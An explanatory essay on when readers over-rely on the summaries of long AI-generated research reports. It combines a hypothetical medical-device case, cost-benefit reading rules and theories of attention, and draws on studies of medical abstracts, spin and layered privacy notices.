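# Over-reliance on the summaries of long AI-generated reports

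## Layered reports and what it means to over-rely on a summary

AI companies now sell research tools, often called "deep research", that search the web to answer a question and return a long report with references. Such a report has three layers: a short summary, a detailed body, and the articles, datasets and web pages the body draws on. Someone making a decision may read only the summary. This can be a good use of their time or a serious mistake, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

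In a hypothetical case, an official at a regional health authority has to decide whether its hospitals may use a new implantable heart monitor. She asks an AI research tool for an assessment and gets a 60-page report. The summary on page 1 includes the sentence "The device is safe in adults." Page 34 makes a narrower claim, that complications were rare "in adults under 65". That page links to the paper on the main trial, where a table of patients' ages shows that 19 of the 412 were over 65. That is too few to show whether the monitor is safe in older people.

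The whole document is a *layered report*. Its *top layer* is the part people read first, and often the only part they read. In this report it is the summary on page 1, but it can also be an abstract, a list of key findings, or the closing message of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps). The *lower layers* are the body, its appendices and logs, and the sources. A *source link* connects a statement in the summary to the passage meant to support it. *Verification cost* is the time and effort needed to check a statement in the summary against the material beneath it. Checking page 34 takes a minute or two. Checking the trial takes more work, since the official has to open the paper, find the right table and know that nineteen patients are too few.

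A reader *relies* on the summary if she lets it settle her judgment without checking it against the lower layers. She *over-relies* if checking would have been worth the effort, or if she follows a summary that the lower layers show to be wrong. Suppose the authority wants the monitor for a sports clinic whose patients are all between 20 and 40. An official who approves it after reading a sentence on page 1 for thirty seconds has lost nothing. If she approves it for a geriatric ward after the same thirty seconds of reading, she over-relies, even if the monitor later proves harmless in old people, because nothing in the 60 pages supported her decision.

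The missing words "under 65" are an *omission*, meaning decision-relevant information that appears in the lower layers but not in the top one. A *fabrication* is a statement in the top layer that the lower layers do not contain, such as a line on page 1 about approvals in three countries when no such approval appears in the body or in any source. It seems more useful to count "safe in adults" as an omission, because adding two words repairs it, although one could argue that it is a fabrication since it covers 80-year-olds, whom hardly anyone tested. A reader who looks up a fabricated sentence can discover that nothing supports it, but an omission may leave her no sentence to look up.

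### How a layered report is made

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, divide the work of deep research tools into interaction, where the system clarifies the question with the user; investigation, where it searches and gathers evidence; and synthesis, where it writes the report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how one such product works. A lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of the question to several subagents. They search in parallel and return condensed findings, in line with Anthropic's view that "the essence of search is compression." The lead agent combines these findings and decides whether to look further. When the research is finished, a separate agent goes through the report and the collected documents to find where citations belong.

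The citations are added after the sentences are written, so a reader who follows a source link to check a claim sees where a later pass found support, which may not be the passage the claim came from.

A workflow with fixed limits makes it possible to estimate how much a report compresses its sources. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research agents, ran seven models through one such workflow in August 2026, with a frozen copy of Wikipedia as the only source. The model splits the question into three research units. In each unit it can search up to three times and open up to twelve stretches of text of at most 6,000 characters each, and it then writes concise evidence notes. A check for gaps can add a fourth unit. The final step writes the report from the question and the notes. Qwen3.8 Max, which performed best, opened an average of 30 stretches per report,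 or up to 180,000 characters of source text. Its reports averaged about 2,300 words, or roughly 15,000 characters.

So a long source reaches the model in pieces, and the model selects which ones to open. In the device case, the table of ages might be in a piece the system never fetched. Designers know that the hand-over between agents is a weak point. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system in which one agent delegates searches to others, instructs subagents not to assume that their reader has seen their searches or reasoning. Every claim must stand on its own, and subagents must drop or flag whatever they cannot support.

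An age limit can disappear as a report is condensed. The trial has a table with nineteen patients over 65. A subagent shortens this to "few older patients" in its notes, the body of the report has "in adults under 65", and the summary, condensed from the body or the notes, has only "in adults". The summary is a third compression of the trial, or a second if the system drafts straight from the source, and the same system made every one. Agreement between the summary and the body is weak evidence that either is right, because both come from the same notes and only the trial is independent. If the note had dropped the age limit, page 1 and page 34 would have matched, with the limit missing from both.

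The amount of reading behind a report also varies widely, and a summary gives little sign of it. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which evaluated research agents against expert reports, counted 53 searches and 50 page reads per report for Claude, compared with 13 searches and 5 page reads for Gemini. The models it ranked include Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that Asta, a scholarly assistant from the research institute Ai2, retrieved a median of 249 passages for reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words.

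Sometimes the lowest layer is not available to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examines 24 systems that carry out research themselves, most of them in computing. Of these, 83% come with public code, but only 38% come with the random seeds or execution traces an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

### How long the reports are

Few real products return 60 pages. The average lengths in the table below come from Huang and colleagues, *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *MiroEval* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *DeepResearchEval* collected its reports between August and November 2025, and *MiroEval* collected its reports in March 2026. *MiroEval* doesn't state the unit in its table of lengths, but the figures are plausible as characters and would be improbably large as words. The page counts are rough estimates that assume six characters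 a word and 500 words a page.

| Reports collected | System | Mean length | Pages, roughly | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sep 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 51,800 characters | 17 | Wang and colleagues |
| Aug–Sep 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 41,300 characters | 14 | Wang and colleagues |
| Nov 2025 | DeepSeek Deep Research | 5,500 characters | 2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Mar 2026 | Kimi K2.5 Deep Research (text-only tasks) | 61,739 (probably characters) | 21 | Ye and colleagues |
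| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 44,311 (probably characters) | 15 | Ye and colleagues |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 22,576 (probably characters) | 8 | Ye and colleagues |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI Deep Research | 16,194 (probably characters) | 5 | Ye and colleagues |
| Jul 2026 | Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 8,987 words | 18 | Huang and colleagues |
| Jul 2026 | o3 Deep Research (OpenAI) | 5,298 words | 11 | Huang and colleagues |
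| Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with web search | 5,273 words | 11 | Huang and colleagues |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 4,447 words | 9 | Huang and colleagues |
| Aug 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with web search | 1,523 words | 3 | Huang and colleagues |

Report length seems to depend as much on the product as on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 15 pages inside Google's research tool and 3 pages with plain web search, though the questions also differed. Lengths also vary widely around the average. For OpenAI's tool, Fan and colleagues found a mean of 6,918 tokens (words or parts of words) with a standard deviation of 4,320. Even with that variation, a report as long as the device assessment would require an exceptional run, several runs joined together, or long appendices. All of these reports answered benchmark questions, and none was written for an official who had to act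 on the result.

Even a report well under 60 pages can take hours to check. Wang and colleagues extracted 87 checkable statements from the average Gemini 2.5 Pro report and 46 from the average OpenAI report. Fan and colleagues paired each claim with each source cited for it and counted 109 pairs per OpenAI report. Checking those pairs at two minutes each, which is optimistic when the source is a medical trial, would take more than three and a half hours.

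Shorter reports would be quicker to check, but they may leave more out. When Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.8 Max to aim for 1,200 words on 24 of their questions, its reports shrank by almost half and their coverage score fell from 49% to 43%. Scoring may also encourage longer reports. In *RubricAtlas*, both judges gave longer reports higher marks. This doesn't establish that length caused the higher marks, but developers who tune their systems to such scores would have little reason to shorten reports.

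### Three ways to miss the age limit

Suppose the official approves the monitor for the geriatric ward. Perhaps she never read past page 1. Perhaps she opened page 34, read "under 65", and kept the view she had formed on page 1, thinking the age limit was just a detail of how the trial was run. Or perhaps she opened the trial itself, checked its complication rates against those in the report, found they matched, and never looked at the table of ages. Her decision is the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't tell from it alone which one occurred.

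Logs of clicks, pages viewed and time spent can show whether readers open the lower layers at all. Readers who open them but keep their first impression despite what they contain are showing *anchoring*, the pull of the first information seen on later judgment. Logs can't detect this, so a researcher has to compare people who saw the summary first with people who received the same lower layers without it, or record each reader's judgment before and after reading the lower layers. To show that people check and still miss an error, an experimenter needs an error whose position is known, usually one planted on purpose, and some proof that the reader looked in the right place.

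These behaviours are easy to confuse. If a log shows that the official opened the trial, we can rule out only that she never looked at it. An experiment may find that most readers miss a planted error, but if nobody recorded what they opened, those readers may have checked carefully and lacked the expertise to recognise the problem.

Older research on automation makes a similar distinction. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review separated complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, the tendency to adopt that advice without independent verification. It attributed both to the way people divide limited attention, and found that people skip verification most when their mental load is high. Neither term describes the reader who did verify but looked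 at the wrong table.

### Automation bias and its two errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people discount information that contradicts the output. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds, both described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software. These are errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the output gave no sign that action was needed.

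The official commits an error of commission when she approves the monitor for the geriatric ward because she read "safe in adults" on page 1. She would commit an error of omission if page 41 carried a warning about interference with pacemakers, the summary didn't mention pacemakers, and she signed an approval with no exclusion for patients who have one. She would not have relied on any false statement, and it would not have occurred to her that there was anything to ask. The term "error of omission" is easy to misread because it refers to what the reader fails to do, not to what the summary leaves out. In the monitor example, the omission of "under 65" from the summary leads the official into an error of commission.

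The term "automation bias" comes from research on people who monitor machines, and the idea does not apply perfectly to layered reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its evidence for both errors from aviation and task monitoring with systems that did not use AI, and describes newer evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. A pilot who doubts an alarm can check other instruments, but the official who doubts page 1 will find it easiest to check page 34, which the same system produced.

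The usual way of measuring automation bias also fits awkwardly here. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a method that counts "negative consultations", in which a person first makes a correct judgment alone, then abandons it after seeing a wrong output. Someone who opens a report to learn about a device usually has no earlier judgment to abandon. The study also treats anchoring as separate from automation bias. A reader can anchor on a summary that a colleague wrote, and over-rely on it, with no machine involved.

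Relying on a summary is not in itself an error. Summaries exist so that people can act without reading everything, and an official who spent half a day on the sources of every report would get through very few reports. Distrust also has drawbacks. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) describes both the habit of deferring to a system, and so failing to check its results against available information, and the opposite habit of disregarding a system's useful contributions out of scepticism about AI. If most summaries are sound, a reader who never checks will usually be right, and checking is worthwhile only where the likely harm from an error exceeds the effort of finding it.

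A study that finds that nine in ten readers never open the sources has measured reliance. To show over-reliance, it would also have to establish that something in the sources contradicted the summary, or that the decision was important enough to make checking them worthwhile.

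## When stopping at the summary is reasonable and when it is a mistake

The official who has read page 1 of the heart monitor report can sign now, or she can spend another half hour on page 34 and the trial. Reading on is worth her time if

q × d × L > c

The chance that the summary misleads the reader on a point that matters to her decision is q, and the chance that reading on would reveal it is d. L is the loss she would avoid by finding out, and c is the value of the time she would spend reading. Reading on saves her qdL on average, so it is worthwhile when qdL is greater than c.

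Suppose, for illustration, that one summary in twenty is misleading (q = 0.05), a reader who continues to the full report finds the problem six times in ten (d = 0.6), and reading it takes 30 minutes. Reading the full report then uncovers a misleading summary in 3% of cases, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from relying on a misleading summary exceeds 30 ÷ 0.03 = 1,000 minutes of staff time, or about two working days. The loss from choosing the wrong supplier of desk lamps is probably smaller than that, while the loss from having to replace monitors in a geriatric ward is far larger.

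These quantities depend on the decision and the reader as well as on the report. For the same summary, q is higher if the monitor is meant for the geriatric ward than for the sports clinic. A cardiologist would probably see that nineteen patients over 65 are too few, while an administrator might read the table and miss the problem. If the administrator's d is only 0.1, her break-even loss rises to 6,000 minutes, and she would do better to send the trial to the cardiologist. If the authority has already signed a contract it cannot leave, L is zero, however bad the summary is.

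The official can also judge the two parts of the half hour separately. Suppose reading page 34 takes two minutes and exposes three in ten misleading summaries, and the trial takes the other 28 minutes and exposes another three in ten. Reading page 34 is then worthwhile if the possible loss is more than about 130 minutes, but the trial is worthwhile only if the loss is more than roughly 1,850. With 1,200 minutes at stake, the full half hour passes the test, but she gains more by reading page 34 and skipping the trial.

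The rule leaves out some effects. Even when a check finds nothing wrong, the reader learns something about how often such summaries mislead, so her first few checks of a new tool are worth more than the rule implies. She may also misread the trial and reject a sound summary, which makes checking less valuable.

### How readers decide when to stop

To apply the rule exactly, the official would need to know q, d and L before reading, but she would learn them partly by reading. Traditional economics assumed that people have this kind of knowledge. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* questioned its picture of an "economic man" with stable preferences, "impressively clear and voluminous" knowledge, and the ability to calculate which option is best. Simon proposed *satisficing* instead, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models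 of Environment*, adds that Simon gave great weight to the structure of the environment in which a person chooses.

A layered report puts the summary first. If the official only needs the report to answer her question and cite a trial, she stops at page 1, which does both. If she is satisficing in this way, changing her standard could change how far she reads. For example, if every approval form had to state the ages of the trial's patients, she would have to read past page 1 to find them, even though the stakes and the effort of reading were the same.

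*Information foraging* theory replaces the fixed standard with a comparison between sources. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) adapts the theory from biologists' models of how animals feed. An animal picks the easy berries on a bush first, so the bush's yield falls, and eventually the animal does better to walk to another bush. The aim is to maximise the rate of gain, R = U / (Ts + Th), where U is the total gained, Ts the time spent searching for sources and Th the time spent exploiting them. Under the marginal value theorem, the best time to leave a source is when its current rate of gain has dropped to the average rate across all sources, including travel time.

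Suppose a summary gives the official six useful facts in three minutes and the body gives nine more in 27 minutes. If she can get the next report in one minute, she learns 1.5 facts a minute by reading only summaries and about 0.5 by reading everything. If the next report takes an hour to get, she learns about 0.10 facts a minute from summaries alone and 0.17 from full reports. So she should read the whole report when reports are hard to get, and only the summary when she can have another at once. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, gives the general result that people should spend less time on each source when they can move between sources more quickly. AI research tools make the next report very quick to get, so the theory predicts that people will read less of each one.

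Putting the best material first has a similar effect. Pirolli and Card studied a browser that sorted documents into clusters, and calculated that listing the most relevant titles first would let users gain information faster, and that users should then leave each cluster sooner. A summary does the same for a report. But their evidence is slight. They timed only four Xerox researchers, including themselves, and measured value by the number of relevant documents collected. That measure suits a literature search better than a safety decision, where one fact on page 34 may overturn the conclusion on page 1.

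A reader also needs some sign that the full report is worth opening. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) includes models of *information scent*, the nearby cues people use to judge the value of something they have not yet opened. The summary "safe in adults under 65" would prompt a reader to ask about older patients, but "safe in adults" would not. On this theory, omissions are hard to catch because they leave no cue to look further.

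### Attention as the scarce resource

Turning to page 34 costs the official almost nothing, and she may still leave it unread because forty other files are waiting. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled this limit by treating a person as a communication channel that can carry only so many bits of information. In an example from Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, a saver has to choose her spending, c, without knowing her wealth, w, exactly. She maximises her expected utility subject to

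I(c; w) ≤ κ

where I is the mutual information between spending and wealth, roughly how closely one follows the other, and κ is her capacity. The price of attending to her wealth is what the same capacity would have earned her elsewhere.

So c in the reading rule goes up when the official's other work becomes more urgent, even if the report stays the same. She also chooses which parts of the report to skip. If her goals depend on the monitor's price and hardly at all on who will wear it, *rational inattention* predicts that she will read the pages on price closely and skip the table of ages.

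Sims distinguishes three easily confused kinds of work: bringing information to a person, processing it once it arrives, and investigating what nobody yet knows. For most individuals, Sims expects delivering information to take little work compared with processing it. A source link mainly helps with delivery, since it brings the trial to the official's screen but she still has to read it. Finding out whether the monitor is safe at age 80 requires new investigation, because a trial with nineteen patients over 65 cannot settle the question however carefully she reads it.

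An official with no time to read could approve the monitor for a small group of patients first, an option that the reading rule omits. The saving example suggests this approach. In the version with logarithmic utility, people who can process less information about their wealth save more of it on average, as a precaution.

### When readers look past the shortcut

Psychologists who study persuasion have put more weight on the reader's goals. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished readers who examine a message's arguments from readers who accept or reject its conclusion based on a simple cue, such as whether they like the speaker. Relying on a cue takes less effort but is less reliable. Chaiken argued that people examine the arguments when they care more about being right than about saving effort.

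In Chaiken's first experiment, 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for either less sleep or a three-term year. He gave two or six arguments, and either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session were swayed more by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by his likability but not by the number of arguments. A second experiment, with students who differed in how much the topic itself mattered to them, produced a similar pattern, though the effect among the highly involved was slight.

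This supports the idea that expected consequences change how people read. The students' situation was quite different from reading a layered report, though, because they all had the full text in front of them and the shortcut was a person's charm rather than a summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to a closer case by treating AI search summaries as shortcuts of the same kind.

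Later work turned the distinction into a rule for when people stop. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe a least-effort principle, that people prefer the easier way of forming a judgment, and a sufficiency principle, that they do more work when the easy way leaves them less confident than they want to be. In an experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken, people with an unimportant task examined the message closely only when it clashed with their expectations, while people with an important task examined it closely either way. If the same holds for AI reports, readers doing a routine task will scrutinize a summary less when it calls a familiar type of device safe than when it calls it dangerous, and they will be more likely to miss errors that agree with what they already thought.

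### Who bears the loss

The rule gives the right answer for an institution only if the reader counts the whole loss, and she often has little reason to. If the official wrongly approves the monitor, most of the harm falls on the patients. Suppose she bears a tenth of the harm but the full burden of reading, which delays her other files. She then compares q × d × L/10 with c, so the total loss above which reading is worthwhile for her rises from 1,000 minutes to 10,000. When the loss is between those two figures, she has good reason to stop at the summary, even though everyone affected, taken together, would be better off if she read on.

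The gap can cause large losses. Say she handles 200 reports a year, each with 5,000 minutes at stake. Reading past the summary would take 30 minutes per report and save an average of 150, a net gain of 400 hours over the year. But only 15 of the 150 minutes saved are her own, less than the 30 she would spend, so she never reads on. The same thing can happen in a benefits office, where a caseworker loses little by trusting a faulty summary, even when the applicant loses an income because of it.

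Readers can also give a possible loss too much weight. An official who would lose her career over one faulty device may spend days on reports that need only ten minutes.

Readers may also care about what other people would lose. Chaiken expected people to read carefully when they think their judgment has important consequences for themselves or for others, and gave the example of jurors, whose verdict affects the defendant rather than themselves. On this view, the official may read to the end for the sake of patients she will never meet, provided she has them in mind. A note on the form saying who will wear the monitor could then help as much as a penalty for a wrong decision. If readers respond only to what they themselves would lose, the note will do very little.

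### Learning from rare errors

The official also has to estimate q, which is hard to do from experience when errors are rare. If 5% of summaries are flawed, the chance that 20 reports include no flawed summary is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. She would have to go through 59 reports to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. In an office of 25 people who each handle 20 reports, about nine would get no flawed summaries. Six or seven would get two or more and might conclude that the tool is worse than it is.

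A reader can receive flawed summaries without noticing the flaws. If one summary in 20 is flawed, a reader who checks every report and catches six flaws in ten still has a 54% chance of catching none in 20 reports. A reader who never checks learns of a flaw only if something goes wrong and someone traces it back to the summary. If that happens for one flaw in five, she has an 82% chance of hearing of none in 20 reports. Intelligence analysts are in a similar position. Bryant writes that they rarely get feedback, because the outcome of the events they analysed becomes known only long afterwards.

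Twenty good summaries justify some more trust in the tool. They are evidence against half of its summaries being bad, but only weak evidence that almost none are, since a tool with a flaw rate of 14% would still produce 20 good summaries in a row about one time in twenty. If the official nevertheless lowers her estimate of q from 5% to 1%, her break-even loss rises from 1,000 minutes to 5,000, so she opens fewer reports and has fewer chances to discover that she was wrong. An update to the model behind the tool could also change the true flaw rate without her knowing.

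Workload makes this worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the review by Parasuraman and Manzey mentioned earlier, ties complacency to competing tasks. A busy official whose tool has never visibly failed has good reason to attend to other work. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after repeated correct operation, whether the automation gave wrong advice or none.

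### Where the theories disagree

In the decision rule, doubling the loss has the same effect as halving the effort of reading. The theories each imply that these two changes can have different effects, but they differ on where this happens. The theories are about markets, document searches, persuasion and the monitoring of machines, so the predictions below are inferences from them.

| Theory | The reader stops when | If the stakes rise | If checking gets cheaper |
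|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | the summary meets her standard | She reads more only if her standard rises too | Little changes once the summary is good enough |
| Information foraging | other sources offer more per minute | She reads more if the details gain value relative to other sources | She reads more, unless the next report gets cheaper as well |
| Rational inattention | her attention is worth more elsewhere | She reads more and neglects other files | She reads more if the change saves thought, and hardly more if it saves only clicks |
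| Heuristic-systematic model | she feels confident enough | She reads more if she feels the consequences matter | Little changes if she already feels confident |
| Complacency | other tasks compete for her attention | Little changes while her workload stays high | She reads more if the change lightens her load |

Source links are a good test of these predictions. If a plain link to the trial makes many more people check, that favours foraging theory. If only a link to the highlighted table of ages has this effect, that supports Sims's distinction between delivering information and processing it. If neither link helps until readers learn that they will have to defend the decision, that favours Chaiken's account. The theories can also be true at the same time. One official may skip page 34 because she is busy, while her colleague skips it because he already feels sure.

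All five theories predict that people will commonly stop at summaries, so observing that they do is little help in choosing between the theories. The theories are also flexible. When the official signs after reading page 1, an economist can always suppose that her attention was worth more elsewhere, and nobody can prove him wrong unless someone measured her workload beforehand. Even if he is right, he has explained her choice without showing that it was good for the patients.

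Theory can't supply the values of q and d either. The worked example's 5% for q and 60% for d are invented, and the break-even loss depends heavily on them. It is 167 minutes at q = 0.2 and d = 0.9, but 10,000 minutes at q = 0.01 and d = 0.3. Estimating q requires comparing real summaries with the material they summarize, and estimating d requires experiments with planted errors.

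## Evidence from reports written by people

People acted on the first page of long documents well before AI systems wrote any. The best evidence on how they do this comes from medicine, where almost every research paper opens with an abstract, a summary of a few hundred words.

### How often doctors stop at the abstract

In a 1998 mail survey, 264 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) estimated that they read only the abstract for 63% of the journal articles they looked at. They spent 4.4 hours a week on journals and admitted that they relied on editors to supply rigorous information. The 143 who had fellowship training in epidemiology and study design gave much the same answers as the rest, so the doctors best able to check a paper apparently didn't check more often.

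Young doctors in Pakistan described similar habits in *Reading habits of medical practitioners*. Their most common approach was to read the abstract and the conclusion, ahead of scanning for a particular fact or reading the whole article.

Both surveys depend on what doctors remember and are willing to admit. Neither covered what the doctors did next, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how many of them changed a prescription because of an abstract, or how many of those changes were mistakes.

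### How often the abstract departs from the paper

*Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles* (Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister, 1999) compared 44 abstracts from each of six general medical journals with the papers they summarized. An abstract counted as deficient if it contained data that disagreed with the body of the paper or did not appear there. Between 18% and 68% of abstracts were deficient, depending on the journal.

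That method catches fabrications and mismatched numbers, but it would not flag "safe in adults", which contains no wrong figure. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, a set of guidelines for authors, also warns that an abstract could seriously mislead readers if it leaves out contrary results, such as side effects.

Some other alarming figures are less relevant than they look. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* includes a cardiology study that compared abstracts from scientific meetings with the full papers that came out later. In that study, 41% of abstracts gave a different treatment effect from the full paper and 24% gave a different sample size, but the researchers who wrote the abstracts may have gathered more data before publishing the papers.

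Medical researchers have paid most attention to *spin*, reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. They usually look for it in trials where the primary outcome (the main thing the trial set out to measure) was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain the difference between the groups. Researchers can still write an upbeat conclusion about such a trial by focusing on a secondary measure or on one group of patients who did well. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* found that a third of articles claiming a treatment worked overstated the case in the abstract's conclusion.

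Reading the body of a paper doesn't necessarily correct a misleading abstract. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 heart trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in 48% of the abstracts' conclusions and 54% of the conclusions in the main text. The same people had written both. A doctor who doubted the abstract and turned to the paper's conclusion would often have found the same slant, and would have needed to read the results, where spin was less common but still appeared in 38% of papers. Similarly, page 1 and page 34 of an AI-generated report can agree because both came from the same notes.

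### Whether a slanted abstract changes a doctor's mind

Researchers have counted spin far more often than they have tested its effect on readers. The systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* covered 35 reports, and only two of them looked at that effect.

One of the two was SPIIN, a randomised trial that Boutron and colleagues published in 2014. They took abstracts of real cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each one without the spin. Then they gave 150 clinicians an original abstract and another 150 a rewritten one. These clinicians were experienced readers. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that they were trial authors, trial investigators and grant reviewers, mostly from Europe and the United States. Those who saw the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial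 on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval was 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be almost nothing or fairly large.

The same readers rated the trial as less rigorous and were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full paper. They seem to have sensed a problem, but their rating of the treatment still shifted. The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so we don't know whether they would have opened the paper.

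Shinohara (2017) pointed out that SPIIN had changed every section of the abstracts, so nobody could tell how much of the effect came from the conclusion. Shinohara's own trial randomised 622 Japanese primary care doctors to versions of abstracts that differed only in the conclusion. The methods and results in both versions stated the primary outcome plainly, even where the original abstract had left it out. The overstated conclusions made no detectable difference to how beneficial doctors thought the treatment was (0.07 points, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42). Doctors who saw an overstated conclusion rated it about one point less valid, so many of them had evidently noticed the overstatement.

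I would not lean too heavily on this null result, because some of the overstatements were mild.

One of the five reported "strong evidence" that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes, and added only that it might slightly improve sleep and mood. A doctor who read that could hardly think the treatment had worked. Two others mentioned only that the treatment was superior.

A later experiment suggests that the plain statement of the result matters a great deal. In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) invented a trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four abstracts for it. Naranex was 1.31 points ahead in all four. The difference was statistically significant in two abstracts (p = 0.04) and not quite significant in the other two (p = 0.06). One abstract in each pair had spin.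 Readers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Naranex was better.

| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant (p = 0.06) | 1 | 6 |
| Significant (p = 0.04) | 7 | 7 |

*Median agreement that Naranex is better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree)*

The jump from 1 to 6 is much larger than the 0.71 points in SPIIN. But the version without spin included the words "no statistically significant difference", and the version with spin left them out. Its readers still had the p-value and the confidence interval, but had to interpret them themselves. Most were probably not well placed to do so, since 81% of the 297 people who finished were students. About a quarter of those randomised never finished.

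The readers whose summary had no spin were not quite right either. A difference of 1.31 points that narrowly misses significance leaves open whether Naranex is better, but a median of 1 means that most of them firmly denied that it was. They had also followed their summary, which happened to be too cautious.

Less expert readers may be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"*, Boutron gave patients and carers news stories about drug studies, with 300 people in each trial. Spin raised their estimate of how likely a treatment was to help by 1.7 to 2.3 points out of 10. But news stories also differ from abstracts, so expertise may not be the reason. Trained readers can also fail to notice spin. In *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, Khanpara and Prakash (2021) report a trial in which most of the practising physiotherapists who read a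 slanted abstract could not spot the slant, although it made only a moderate difference to their confidence in the treatment.

An abstract has layers of its own, because its conclusion summarizes the results a few lines above. The conclusion did not sway the doctors in Shinohara's study, who could see the decisive fact stated plainly in the same abstract. It did sway Jankowski's readers, who had to interpret numbers to find that fact. If this difference explains the results, being able to check a summary easily protects people only when what they find is easy to understand. None of these experiments let participants open the full paper, so they can't show how many would have done so.

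### Privacy notices with a short layer on top

Website privacy policies are more like the layered report. McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that reading one takes about ten minutes, based on the policies of 75 popular websites and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Some companies therefore show a one-screen overview first, with a link to the full text.

In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested how well people understood privacy policies in different formats. In 2008 they showed 749 internet users one policy each, with the company's name changed to "Acme", and asked four questions about it. Some saw the ordinary full policy, some a layered version, and some a standardised report generated by a tool called Privacy Finder. The hardest question was whether the company could use their phone number for telemarketing. It was answered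 correctly by 28% of those who saw a layered notice, 39% of those who saw an ordinary policy and 61% of those who saw a Privacy Finder report. Guessing among the three possible answers would have given 33%.

Comparing 28% with 39% is not quite fair, because the ordinary policies came from six companies and the layered ones from only three. The table includes only those three companies.

| Correct answers, full policy → layered | Microsoft | IBM | O'Reilly |
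|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 96% → 86% | 86% → 69% | 100% → 80% |
| Is there a link to opt out of marketing email? | 33% → 18% | 29% → 19% | 93% → 92% |
| Can the company share your email address with marketers? | 49% → 52% | 67% → 56% | 50% → 62% |
| Can it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 41% → 16% | 42% → 33% | 26% → 34% |

The average for these companies on telemarketing falls from about 36% to 28%, mostly because of Microsoft. Each figure is based on roughly 50 people, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the layered version did worse in nine of the twelve comparisons.

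People looking for O'Reilly's opt-out link did as well with the short notice as with the full policy, and took 2.2 minutes instead of 3.4. The researchers had written that notice themselves, following published guidelines, and included the opt-out text. Microsoft's short notice mentioned a web form without explaining what it was for, and only 18% of people got the answer.

McDonald and colleagues concluded that people did not go on to the full policy when the short notice lacked what they needed. They inferred this from the wrong answers and did not log clicks. But people with layered notices spent an average of 5.7 minutes on the telemarketing question, which is a long time to look at one screen, so some may have opened the full policy, searched it and given up. Earlier testing of Privacy Finder does support the researchers' conclusion, because people rarely expanded its short report to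 see the details.

These participants had been asked about telemarketing, so they knew there was something to find. The health official lacks that advantage, because nobody asks about patients over 65. The participants also rated the layered notices as easier to understand than the other formats, but got more answers wrong with them, so a reader's sense of having understood a document is a poor guide to whether she should read on.

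### Summaries that did no harm, or helped

In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2009), Beshears, Choi and colleagues asked people to choose investment funds using either full prospectuses or the short Summary Prospectus that US regulators had introduced. The short version saved people time and made no detectable difference to which funds they chose.

That could mean the summary held everything that mattered, or that readers of the full prospectus used it poorly. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Even when the investment was to last only a month, both groups failed to avoid funds with high sales charges, which a month's returns were unlikely to recover. In the terms of the reading rule, d was close to zero, and reading the longer document would have wasted their time. The regulator had also fixed what a Summary Prospectus must contain,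 which nobody has done for an AI summary of a company's reports.

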